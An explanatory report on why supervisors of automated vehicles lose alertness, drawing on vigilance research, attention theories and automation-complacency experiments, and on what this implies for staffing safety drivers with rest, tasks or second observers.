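# How supervisors of automated vehicles stay alert: reliability, stimulation and second observers

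## What does a safety driver do, and why might a good system make the job harder?

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck whose software steers, brakes and accelerates without human help for at least part of a journey. Developers test that software on public roads before it can handle every situation there. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, note that most countries with rules for such tests require at least one human supervisor for each vehicle. In this report, a supervisor is a person who watches an automated system and must step in when it fails. A safety driver is a supervisor who sits in the driver's seat of an automated test vehicle. BSI, the British standards body, defines the role in *Safety driver* (2023), an entry in its list of automated-driving terms. The role includes watching the road, recognising difficult situations, noticing when the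 vehicle departs from its expected behaviour, and being able to drive when needed.

Driver assistance, such as lane keeping or cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead, helps a person who is still driving. An automated driving system does the driving itself, within limits of place, speed and weather that its developer sets. Passengers in a finished vehicle of this kind could ignore the road, but somebody in a test vehicle has to watch it because the test is meant to find where the software goes wrong.

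A takeover is the moment when the supervisor assumes control. Some systems signal the need for one with a chime or a message. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice* for trials of automated vehicles, the safety driver must be able to resume control even without a signal. This requirement allows for silent failures, which trigger no alert and which only the supervisor can catch. For example, a car may fail to register a cyclist in front of it and drive on as smoothly as before.

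### The shift

The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* describes the working day of Sherman Seng, a 24-year-old safety operator on driverless shuttles in Singapore in 2026. Seng starts at about 8am with vehicle checks, cleaning and a briefing, takes passengers from 9.30am, and usually finishes at about 6.30pm. While the shuttle moves, he keeps his hands off the wheel and records its mistakes, such as abrupt braking, sharp turns and indecision about giving way to oncoming traffic. He gets up to stretch every two hours.

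The 26 Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed in 2022 worked either alone or with one or more engineers in the car. Some also recorded data or maintained hardware. Their employers had different rules about when to take over. One company wanted its drivers to act as soon as something felt wrong, while another asked them to wait a little so that engineers could see what the car would have done. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox vehicles have injured test drivers, some of whom needed months away from work.

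The fullest account of the tedium comes from two former Uber operators interviewed by CityLab (2018), a news site about cities. They spoke days after an Uber test car with a lone safety driver killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Ryan Kelley had worked in Pittsburgh; the other operator, who had worked in Tempe, stayed anonymous because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. They described shifts of 8 to 10 hours with one scheduled half-hour lunch break. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands hovering near the wheel, and often sent them round the same loop for a whole shift so that the software would learn the streets. Uber's spokesperson said drivers could rest for 10 to 15 minutes as often as they needed, but Kelley said some managers had pressed him to skip breaks.

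The Tempe operator said that as the software improved, he could go an hour or two without a single takeover, and he would start to think "maybe I could take my eyes off the road". Kelley felt his attention wane some hours into a night shift and did not always trust himself in the car. Uber had dismissed both men earlier that year, Kelley for rolling through a stop sign, which he disputes, and the Tempe operator for using his phone while the car was moving, so neither is a disinterested witness. But the Tempe operator's admission goes against his own interest, because the lapse he describes is close to the one he was fired for.

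According to the same article, Uber's cars on one Tempe loop averaged 0.67 miles between human interventions in one week of March 2017. At 25 miles an hour, that is a takeover roughly every minute and a half. This is a fleet average, so it compares only roughly with one man's memory of his quiet stretches, but it suggests how much the work could change. A driver who intervenes every minute or two has a very different job from one who waits an hour or two.

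The two men also talked about losing their co-pilots. Uber began its Pittsburgh tests with two operators in every vehicle, the second in the passenger seat with a laptop. Towards the end of 2017 it moved many operators to working alone, which both men thought was premature. The co-pilot had helped keep the person at the wheel stimulated and, Kelley said, had watched the sidewalks for anyone about to dart into traffic. The co-pilot was a second observer, which in this report means another person who watches the same vehicle or road, with or without access to the controls.

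Uber replied that the second operator's only job had been to note what was happening around the car at each intervention, which the company had found it could do afterwards from the vehicle's logs. It said the operator behind the wheel had always been responsible for safety. This is compatible with Kelley's account, because Uber was describing the task it had assigned and Kelley was describing what happened in the car. If both are right, Uber considered the loss of a note-taker but had no reason to consider that it was also losing a second person watching the road.

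J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on automated vehicles since the 1990s, said in the article that older systems were in some way safer because they were not as good. An early form of adaptive cruise control could detect only moving objects, so the person supervising it had to watch for any vehicle ahead that stopped. Gerdes said it was always clear when to be ready "because the system had issues frequently enough". The supervisor had to step in often, and in a situation known in advance. A better system fails less often, but the (remaining) failures may be ones nobody predicted. Gerdes, who tests on closed tracks, always has a second person in the car.

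By contrast, 24 of the 26 safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed said that they had to pay much more attention when supervising than when driving themselves, and some felt their focus sharpen as a drive went on. These drivers worked on busy urban roads, in cars that still made many mistakes, and seldom drove for more than an hour at a time. Chu and colleagues add that people in a sensitive job may be reluctant to admit inattention. If the drivers' accounts are accurate, they fit Gerdes's remark, because a crowded street and a fallible car give a supervisor a lot to react to. They fit equally well with the simpler explanation that most people can stay attentive for an hour.

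### Vigilance and complacency

Psychologists have terms for what Kelley described. *Vigilance* is sustained attention to a task in which the events to be detected are rare and unpredictable. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of driving on a long, straight highway with little traffic, where the driver seldom has to respond, and contrasts it with driving in a city at rush hour, which demands constant and more intense processing. The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection, or the slowing of responses, as time on watch grows, as when a proofreader catches every misprint in the first chapter but misses several in the tenth. The usual measure is the *miss rate*, the share of failures that the supervisor does not catch in time.

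*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than it needs, typically because it seldom fails. Many people stop rereading their messages once a spelling checker has proved reliable, usually without harm. The Tempe operator reasoned similarly that the car would react if anything happened. Complacency is easy to confuse with the decrement because both lead to missed failures, but they should respond to different remedies. Rest relieves the decrement, which builds up within a watch, but a driver can come back from lunch fully rested and still be complacent, because complacency builds up over weeks of good experience with a machine.

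There are two kinds of attention. A person reading in a café stays focused on the page intentionally, which is *goal-directed attention*. If a waiter drops a tray of glasses, the reader looks up without deciding to. This is *stimulus-driven attention*, which is drawn by movement, noise or sudden change. Hemmerich and colleagues note that outside stimuli can sometimes override a person's deliberate control. A safety driver on an empty road has to rely almost entirely on goal-directed attention.

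The word "event" covers both the signals a supervisor must detect, such as failures, and the background events among which they appear. The *event rate* is the number of things per minute the supervisor must look at and judge, whether or not they are failures. An airport screener who inspects ten bags a minute works at an event rate of ten, even if no bag all day contains a knife. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of laboratory research written with tank crews in mind, reports that people detect signals more slowly and less accurately when background events come faster, and that their performance also declines more steeply over time. When signals come more often, detection improves. Any claim that events keep a supervisor alert should therefore specify which kind. A car that often needs help produces signals, while a busy street produces mostly background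 events. But a street is more varied than the repeated flashes and tones of a laboratory task, so the finding may not fully apply there.

### Mackworth's clock and Bainbridge's ironies

Research on vigilance began in wartime, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why British airborne radar observers missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch, even though they were well trained and motivated. Mackworth published the results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face one step every second and occasionally skipped one. Participants had to report each skip. There were 12 in 20 minutes, or one in every hundred movements.

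Detection fell markedly after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. The National Academies put the drop at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that. A half-hour break fully restored performance.

Two variations of Mackworth's clock test bear directly on safety drivers. In one, participants watched the clock while also waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting made them worse at the main task throughout, but their performance rose sharply when the single message came after an hour. In the other, Mackworth added a second display and warned participants to expect more signals when an aircraft on it entered a danger zone, but this did not change their performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) similarly summarise Mackworth's results in *The vigilance decrement*, writing that an interruption, a rest or feedback on performance could reduce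 or remove the decrement, but urging people to be especially attentive could not.

The telephone result illustrates both the case for outside stimulation and the main objection to it, since the same telephone that made participants more alert had been taking some of their attention for an hour. The call also interrupted participants and encouraged them to try harder, so either could explain the effect. The failure of the danger-zone warning makes the interruption the more likely cause, but does not settle the question.

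Thirty-five years later, in *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) applied this research to automation in chemical plants and on flight decks, where a person stood by to take over in abnormal conditions. The paper defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. They also ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than a person. Manual skill decays without use, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may be out of practice just when something unusual has gone wrong. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training because operators rarely have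 to take over.

Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that it is "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely abnormalities for much more than half an hour, and that an operator will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The first claim is stronger than the clock test supports, because a 10 percent fall in detection is serious for a submarine patrol or a test car but does not make monitoring impossible. Bainbridge proposed leaving the watching to automatic alarms, but then asked who would notice if the alarm system failed silently. Bainbridge also doubted that record-keeping would hold operators' attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

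### The argument in four steps

Kelley's co-pilot, Gerdes's old cruise control and Mackworth's telephone all suggest the same argument about how to staff a test fleet. Its steps follow, each with the questions that test it.

1. Over long periods, attention leans on events from outside. People can hold it by intention for a while, but not for a whole shift. The test of this step is why attention would depend on outside events at all, and whether tiredness or boredom explains the same lapses.
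2. Reliable automation removes those events. Reliability here is the share of situations that the automation handles correctly without help, and as it rises the supervisor has less and less to respond to. This step requires that people miss more failures when automation is steadily reliable, and that the same thing happens to drivers supervising automated cars on real roads.
3. A busy task or a companion can replace the missing events. Two separate questions arise here: whether giving the supervisor more to do helps, and whether a second observer keeps the first one alert.
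4. Staffing should therefore provide one or the other. Crashes with a lone safety driver, the way companies staff and supervise their fleets now, and the way staffing should change as vehicles improve all bear on this conclusion.

The third step could fail even if the first two are sound, because a task that keeps a driver awake may also keep the driver's eyes off the road, and a driver and a companion may each assume that the other is watching. The fourth step does not follow from the first three alone, because it assumes that extra work and a companion are the only remedies. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour away from the clock, with no companion and no extra task, so a company that wants alert safety drivers could also shorten the time they spend watching.

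## Why would attention depend on events from outside?

Neuroscientists largely agree on how attention moves from one second to the next, but much less on why it fades over an hour. The case for keeping a safety driver stimulated depends mostly on why attention fades.

### Two attention networks

In 2002 the neuroscientists Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman proposed that goal-directed and stimulus-driven attention rely on separate networks in the brain. *The Reorienting System of the Human Brain* (Corbetta, Patel and Shulman, 2008) reviewed the evidence. The dorsal network, in the upper part of the parietal and frontal lobes, holds a person's current goals and makes the visual areas more sensitive to whatever matches them. It becomes active before anything appears, for example when someone expects an object at a particular spot. The ventral network lies lower, mainly in the right half of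 the brain. It responds when something important appears, especially where the person was not attending. Corbetta and Shulman suggested that it interrupts the dorsal network so that attention can move.

While a person concentrates, the brain suppresses the ventral network, which helps keep distractions out. The network responds more to importance than vividness. In one experiment that Corbetta and colleagues describe, a red square among green ones drew people's attention even though it did not help them find what they were looking for, but the ventral network did not respond to it. If outside events do keep a supervisor ready, events that matter to the driving may therefore be more effective than those that are merely bright or loud. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment was about shifts of attention that take a fraction of a second.

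*The role of transcranial magnetic stimulation in understanding attention-related networks* describes goal-directed attention as slow, sustained and effortful, and stimulus-driven attention as quick, transient and automatic. A person can sustain goal-directed attention for as long as they keep up the goal and the effort. Stimulus-driven attention reaches a sudden cue in about 100 to 120 milliseconds, according to *Role of endogenous and exogenous attention in task-relevant visual perceptual learning*. It lasts only if events keep coming and stay surprising.

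Dissegna, Betteto and colleagues (2025), in *The dual impact of irrelevant visual onsets*, found that a sudden flash quickly becomes less distracting with repetition. Participants judged the tilt of a small striped patch in the middle of a screen. On some trials, a white disk flashed off to one side a tenth of a second before the patch appeared. When the disk appeared on a fifth of the trials, it slowed responses by 35 milliseconds in the first hundred trials and by only 9 in the last hundred. When it appeared on at least half of the trials, participants eventually responded faster with it than without it. A further experiment found that the disk helped because participants had learned when to expect the patch, not because it made them more alert in general.

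A regular chime in a test car would probably become less effective at drawing the driver's attention in the same way, and it could not warn the driver of a coming silent failure. Traffic may hold the driver's attention for longer because it keeps changing.

### When too little happens

The two networks explain how a sudden event captures attention, but not why a person who wants to keep watching gets worse at it. Hemmerich and colleagues sort the older explanations into underload theories, in which the task demands too little, and overload theories, in which it demands too much.

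The oldest underload theory concerns arousal, the body's level of wakefulness and readiness to react. Monotony lowers arousal, and a drowsy observer takes in less. According to this theory, anything that wakes the observer should help, even if it is unrelated to the task. *The Watching* (Gawron, 2019) lists four kinds of evidence for it. Observers detect less when physiological recordings show lower arousal. Caffeine and nicotine reduce the vigilance decrement, and so does loud sound. People threatened with an electric shock watch better than people who are not. The National Academies also describe an experiment in which brief whiffs of peppermint improved detection.

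Other results fit the theory badly. Gawron notes that newly trained operators show a steeper decrement than experienced ones, although they seem to be more motivated and more aroused. Bored observers can evidently be tense as well as drowsy. The National Academies describe a three-hour experiment in which adrenaline and noradrenaline rose both in people watching for slightly brighter lights and in people working a demanding set of buttons, levers and pedals.

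Sleepiness causes similar lapses, which are easy to mistake for the effect of a dull task. In a simulated radar task, detection fell from 100 percent to 70 percent as the time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours. Sleep loss has its worst effects in the early morning. Ryan Kelley, the former Uber operator whose attention waned on night shifts, may have lacked sleep as well as events to react to. But sleepiness cannot be the whole explanation, because detection usually falls within the first half hour of a watch, long before a rested person needs to sleep.

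In the late 1990s the psychologists Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues argued that when the same events repeat and signals are far apart, people withdraw their effort from the task and go on responding out of habit. Their mindlessness theory differs from the arousal theory because a person can be wide awake and still mindless, like a commuter who arrives home with no memory of the last few miles. It predicts that such a person should be helped by variety but not by more of the same events. In support of the theory, Robertson, Manly and colleagues found that people who report many everyday slips of attention do worse on a task designed to encourage routine. Other researchers had found that such people do as well as anyone on a standard vigilance task but consider it more demanding, which suggests that they make up for their absent-mindedness with extra effort.

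Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. A supervisor whose car does nearly everything would then have less capacity than usual when a takeover suddenly raises the demand. Giving the supervisor more to do should help, up to a moderate level, because it keeps capacity from shrinking. This theory explains a clumsy takeover more directly than it explains a steady decline over half an hour.

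### When watching is hard work

The main overload theory starts from the observation that people find watching exhausting. In their 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue against the older view that watching takes little effort and that understimulation causes the decrement. They propose that an observer has a limited supply of mental resources, uses some of it to judge each event, and cannot replenish it without stopping, so detection falls as the supply runs down. Helton and Russell (2015) add that the resources that decline are specific ones for controlling thought, rather than willpower in general.

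The depletion theory predicts that observers will perform worse when there are more events, which is consistent with the laboratory findings on event rate. It also predicts that an extra task will do harm and that only rest will help. Supporters of the theory rely heavily on workload ratings. According to the National Academies, people generally rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic or tests of grammatical reasoning. Warm, Dember and Hancock even wrote in 1996 that "under load is a myth" (quoted by Gawron).

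*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested the mindlessness theory. Sixty-four students each spent 50 minutes alone in a soundproof chamber, without a watch or a phone, playing the part of quality inspectors in an electronics factory. Pictures of parts appeared on a screen 20 times a minute, for a fifth of a second each. Every picture showed a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. Both small dots were one centimetre from the large one, except in the one part in twenty that was damaged, where one of them was half a centimetre further out.

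Half of the students did a standard vigilance task, pressing a key whenever they saw a damaged part. The other half did the task that Robertson and colleagues had designed to encourage mindlessness. They pressed the key for every good part and held back for a damaged one, so they made the same movement about 19 times a minute. If routine leads people to withdraw effort, these students should have found their task less demanding and less stressful than the standard one.

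Grier and colleagues had half of each group fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that scores workload from 0 to 100, at the end of the session. The other half filled in the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire before and after the session. The researchers also had another 64 students sort playing cards by suit for four minutes, to check that the questionnaires could register an easy task.

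Detection fell over time in both vigilance groups. Both rated their workload near the upper end of the scale, with almost identical ratings, while the card sorters rated theirs near the lower end. Both vigilance groups also finished more worried, more distressed and less engaged than the card sorters, and did not differ significantly from each other on these measures. Both came to think more about how well they were doing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their minds had wandered from the task.

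These results count against the idea that people stop trying, but they are weaker evidence that the students' resources ran out. The students rated their workload only once, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether their effort fell during the session. The questionnaire also counts frustration, which the National Academies name as one of the two main reasons vigilance tasks score so high, and a bored person can be very frustrated. Both vigilance groups ended below the questionnaire's norm for engagement, which covers alertness, motivation and concentration. An underload theorist would expect this result.

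The detection scores are harder to interpret. Detection fell less in the task that was supposed to be more mind-numbing, which also seems to count against mindlessness. But students in that task signaled a detection by not pressing a key, so some apparent detections may have been presses they missed for other reasons. They wrongly failed to press for about 16 percent of the good parts, compared with a false alarm rate of 3 percent in the standard task.

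Some evidence also supports the underload view. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, or did better when researchers made a task more varied or engaging. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement, although they still missed many signals. In another experiment, though, the decrement began with the first signal when people watched three displays at once.

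People may perform best at a middle level of demand, where they are neither idle nor overloaded. Hemmerich and colleagues report a recent study in which performance declined at low and high mental load but held steady in between. The result does not always replicate, and nobody has established what level of demand counts as the middle for a person supervising a car.

### When attention goes elsewhere

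Two newer theories do not assume that any mental resource runs out. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed one of them, resource control theory, in 2015. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* sets out its main claims. A person has a fixed pool of attention, which the task and unrelated thoughts share. The mind naturally drifts towards unrelated thoughts, and keeping it on the task takes executive control (the ability to direct one's own thinking), which weakens over time. Mind-wandering does no harm as long as the task leaves attention to spare.

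If this is right, a safety driver could daydream through an hour of faultless driving without any visible problem, then be unable to react in time when the car fails to detect a cyclist. Events on the road should help if they bring the driver's mind back to it, but an unrelated side task should not, because it draws on the same pool of attention as watching the road.

Some evidence supports the theory. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* cites several studies in which people reported more mind-wandering and performed worse the longer they worked on a task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, a 2022 test of the theory, found that executive control declined along with vigilance. But Hemmerich and colleagues call the correlation between the two declines relatively small and cite another study that found no decline in executive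 control. They also find the theory's explanation of why control weakens rather abstract. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people come to watch with less effort because they learn that a signal is unlikely.

In their 2013 opportunity-cost theory, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that people constantly and mostly unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing a task against that of whatever else they could be doing. Attention moves when the alternative looks better. Watching a quiet road offers less benefit, so a phone within reach is more likely to draw attention away. On this theory, interest and reward should help a supervisor stay attentive, but stimulation should help only if it makes watching more worthwhile.

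Recent experiments fit this theory fairly well. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes two studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed the decline in performance and reduced mind-wandering and the use of other media. Smilek helped devise the resource-control theory, so this summary is not neutral, but both newer theories predict the result. A simple depletion theory does not, because interest should not restore resources that have been used up.

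Motivation did not protect Mackworth's radar observers from the decrement, however. Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards improve performance only for a short time. They also cite a study in which people reading mammograms did not become less sensitive to signs of cancer over time, and they suggest that the high stakes may have helped. It is not clear why high stakes would protect mammogram readers but not radar observers.

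Regular feedback on performance is another promising remedy. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, found that it reduced the decrement, and that its effect depended on the observer's cognitive ability. This does not settle the dispute, because feedback might motivate people, break up a routine or bring a wandering mind back to the task.

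Closer measurement may do more to separate the theories. An observer can miss a signal because signals have become harder to distinguish from ordinary events (a loss of sensitivity), because the observer has become more reluctant to report them (a shift in bias), or because the observer was not attending at that moment (a lapse). In a 2026 paper that Lupiáñez and colleagues cite, McCarley and colleagues found that bias, lapses and guessing changed during a watch while sensitivity did not. This is some evidence against the depletion theory if worn-out observers should find signals harder to distinguish. But the National Academies concluded in 1993 that sensitivity does fall in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast event rate, so depletion may still explain some kinds of watching.

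A safety driver who has lost sensitivity does not see that the car is drifting, while one whose bias has shifted sees the drift but waits for more proof before touching the wheel, perhaps expecting the car to correct itself as it has every time before. Stimulation would not obviously change that expectation.

### What each theory predicts for a safety driver

The table shows what each theory implies for four changes to a supervisor's job. Most entries are inferences from each theory's proposed mechanism, especially those about having company.

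| Theory | More events in the monitored scene | An unrelated side task | A rest | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | Helps | Helps if it is stimulating | Helps if the break is livelier than the watch | Helps |
| Mindlessness | Helps if the events vary | Helps only if it breaks the routine of watching | Helps by breaking the routine | Helps if the companion interrupts the routine |
| Shrinking capacity | Helps up to a moderate load | Helps up to a moderate load | Little effect, because demand is just as low afterwards | Helps if it adds a moderate load |
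| Depletion | Harms | Harms | Helps | Harms if conversation takes effort; helps if the companion shares the watching |
| Failing control | Helps if the events bring the mind back to the road | Harms, unless it only replaces mind-wandering | Helps if control recovers | Helps if the talk is about the road |
| Opportunity cost | Helps if the events make watching worthwhile | Harms if it is more rewarding than watching | Helps if the driver can do what watching prevented | Depends on whether the companion or the road is more interesting |

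Only the low-arousal theory supports, without qualification, the claim that stimulation keeps a supervisor attentive, and its evidence is the oldest and most contested. The shrinking-capacity theory supports the claim up to a point. Under the mindlessness, failing-control and opportunity-cost theories, the kind of stimulation matters more than the amount. A junction with unpredictable traffic might return a driver's attention to the road, while a podcast would draw it away. The depletion theory predicts that both would make the driver less attentive.

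Rest should help under nearly every theory, so the recovery of Mackworth's participants after a half-hour break does little to show which theory is right. For the same reason, rest is a safer choice for a company that must act before psychologists agree. In *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, Prendez (2026) reviewed 52 studies covering 18 ways of maintaining vigilance. Prendez considered sleep and breaks among the most sustainable in real workplaces, along with changes to the task, meditation, and substances people eat or drink.

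Mackworth's telephone experiment is a weaker test of these theories than it first appears. The low-arousal theory explains why performance improved when the call came, because a ringing telephone wakes people up, but not why it was worse while participants waited. Depletion and failing control explain the worse performance, because listening for a call uses attention needed to watch the clock. They can also explain the improvement if participants believed no other call would come and so stopped listening. In that case the call helped by ending a distraction, and a side task that lasted a whole shift would impair performance without the later improvement.

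## Do people miss more failures when automation is steadily reliable?

Theories of attention disagree about what stimulation does for a supervisor, but researchers can test the second step of the staffing argument without resolving that disagreement. If reliable automation takes away what attention needs, people should miss a larger share of its failures as it becomes more reliable. Most of the experiments use simulated cockpits because airlines automated long before carmakers did.

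*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) cites a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed just after take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing 154 people. The crew had skipped the checklist that would have shown the wing flaps and slats were still retracted, and the system that should have warned them was not working. Prinzel blames the accident partly on the crew's complacent reliance on automation. However, a single accident cannot show whether the crew would have been more careful with less reliable equipment.

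An early laboratory study looked for complacency but did not find it. As Prinzel describes it, participants in 1989 monitored simulated air traffic, some of them with an automated aid that helped prevent collisions. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, once early and once late. People were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second, although growing complacency should have made them slower.

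### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) suspected that the air-traffic participants had stayed alert because they had only one thing to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, they report two experiments with 40 people in total, using a flight simulation on a personal computer over four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants.

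Each participant did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the middle of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised four gauges whose pointers normally wobbled around the centre. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one pointer shifted away from the centre. Usually the automation detected the shift, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it did not, the failure was silent, meaning that a green "OK" light stayed on and only the pointer revealed the fault. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the computer reset the gauge.

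For one group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5 percent reliability), leaving two for the person to catch. For a second group, it caught nine (56.25 percent), leaving seven. For a third, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

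The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From then on, the people whose automation varied in reliability caught a larger share of the failures, and their lead grew. After the fourth block they were catching more than 80 percent, while detection stayed low in the constant-reliability groups. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched off the automation that watched the gauges. The constant-reliability groups improved when they had to catch every fault themselves, but they still did not do as well as the others.

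More surprisingly, the two constant groups did not differ significantly, even though one had to catch seven failures every ten minutes and the other only two. Seven in ten minutes is one every 86 seconds, slightly more often than the operators on Uber's Tempe loop had to intervene in March 2017. If frequent failures were enough to keep a supervisor attentive, the group with seven should have done well. Gerdes's remark about the old cruise control therefore needs a qualification. Frequent failures may help only if the supervisor knows when to expect them, and the people watching the gauges did not.

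The result also shows that a miss rate alone is a poor measure of safety. If two groups catch the same share of failures, the one with seven failures per block misses three and a half times as many as the one with two. If failures become five times as frequent, the miss rate has to fall to less than a fifth of what it was for people to miss fewer failures overall. More reliable automation can therefore make a supervisor worse at catching failures and still make the whole system safer. In the simulator, people and automation together did catch more faults when reliability changed than when it was constant. But a company could not responsibly make its car less reliable every other ten minutes to keep the driver attentive.

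### Why would constancy matter?

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*. People form an impression of a device when they first encounter it, and stop reconsidering that impression when the device behaves the same way again. A householder who decides in the first week that the boiler needs no attention may not check its pressure gauge for years. When the reliability of automation changes every ten minutes, people don't have time to form a fixed impression of it.

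Some later evidence supports the idea that first impressions last. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on their performance while working with automation whose reliability changed from block to block. Its initial reliability affected their trust in it, but their trust did not track the later changes. Trust fell in both groups, however, so a good start did not leave people permanently satisfied.

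How recently the automation failed also matters. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code with little help. Participants were more likely to catch a silent defect if it came immediately after a visible failure, but this advantage shrank if the agent did something correctly in between. One participant who had unexpectedly failed a task suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the next round. A safety driver who has just grabbed the wheel may likewise watch closely for a while, then relax after the car handles the next junction well.

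Recent failures alone cannot explain the result with the gauges, since the group with constant low reliability had more of them than the group with changing reliability. But the failures were silent, so a participant who missed one might never have learned about it. Automation that was right 56 percent of the time could have seemed much more reliable than it was to someone who missed most of its failures. This may be why the two constant groups did equally badly, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

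### When watching is the only task

In the other 1993 experiment, participants supervised only the gauges. They caught failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. Complacency appeared only when participants had other tasks to do as well.

The people with the least to do were the best at catching failures, which counts against the view that a busy task keeps a supervisor engaged. On the low-arousal theory, they should have been the least aroused and therefore the worst. The simplest explanation is that they had no other task to watch. On this reading, complacency depends largely on how people divide their attention between tasks, and someone who is fully awake can still divide it badly.

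A safety driver who only watches the road resembles the participants who monitored only gauges. Sherman Seng, who records his shuttle's mistakes as he rides, is closer to the participants with three tasks, and so is a driver using a phone. The gauge-only results are just partly reassuring about drivers who only watch the road, because the sessions lasted half an hour, and detection on Mackworth's clock fell markedly only after the first half hour. The failures also came minutes apart, and a driver who waits two hours for one may take up another task unprompted.

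### Rarer failures

Real supervisors rarely see several failures in ten minutes. In a more realistic experiment in 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the automation fail only once, either early or late in a half-hour session. Having other tasks made people worse at detecting the failure, and fewer people with other tasks caught a late failure than an early one. So the problem did not depend on having many failures to catch. Because each person either catches the single failure or misses it, researchers need many people to estimate a detection rate with this design.

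In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) raised reliability to levels they considered realistic. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The researchers also tested whether people would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. As reliability increased, participants trusted the system more and monitored it less well, and their monitoring was severely impaired when the automation was very reliable. Their performance also declined as they gained experience with the system, which suggests that a long-serving safety driver could be more at risk than a new one.

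Bailey's (2004) doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies. It adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored worse overall. The complexity of the monitoring was one of the strongest influences on performance. People did worse on displays that took more thought to interpret, and kept getting worse as they gained experience. A busy street also takes more thought to interpret than an empty one, so its liveliness may help a driver less than one would expect.

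Bailey and Scerbo found that the level of reliability matters, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues had found no difference between 56.25 and 87.5 percent reliability. The two results are compatible if the level matters mainly when it is close to 100 percent, and the 1992 report limited its finding to the range it covered. In an experiment cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand.

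Automation that misses nearly half of all faults is also unlikely to represent the less reliable test cars. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies in 2007 and found that automation less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than no automation. A car that mishandled nearly half of all situations would not be sent out on the road. For a test fleet, the relevant comparison is between a car that fails every few minutes and one that fails every few weeks, and no laboratory session lasts long enough to make that comparison.

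### A two-hour watch over four drones

An experiment at the University of Central Florida, with 131 students, suggests a different answer. Each student spent two hours in charge of four simulated drones. In one task, the student counted green diamonds among other shapes on a map. In another, the student had to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones that differed slightly in size and barrel length. The automation recommended an answer every time, and the student had to accept or change it. It was right 86.7 percent of the time for about half of the students and 60 percent for the others.

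Students with the better automation were more accurate on both tasks, but they did not necessarily catch a larger share of its mistakes. A student who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 87 percent with the good automation and 60 percent with the bad. Accuracy on the tank task fell during the session, and it fell further and for longer with the less reliable automation. Students with the less reliable automation also rated their workload higher, at 40 out of 100 compared with 32. Performance on the easier counting task held up better over the two hours.

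On the tank task, the students accepted fewer of the recommendations as time passed, even when the automation was good, whereas complacency should have made them accept more. The researchers suggest that evaluating the automation had become an extra chore, which tired students dropped. In the last 15 minutes, accuracy recovered to its starting level in both groups, so the students evidently still had some spare capacity. They probably recovered because the map showed that the drones had almost finished their routes.

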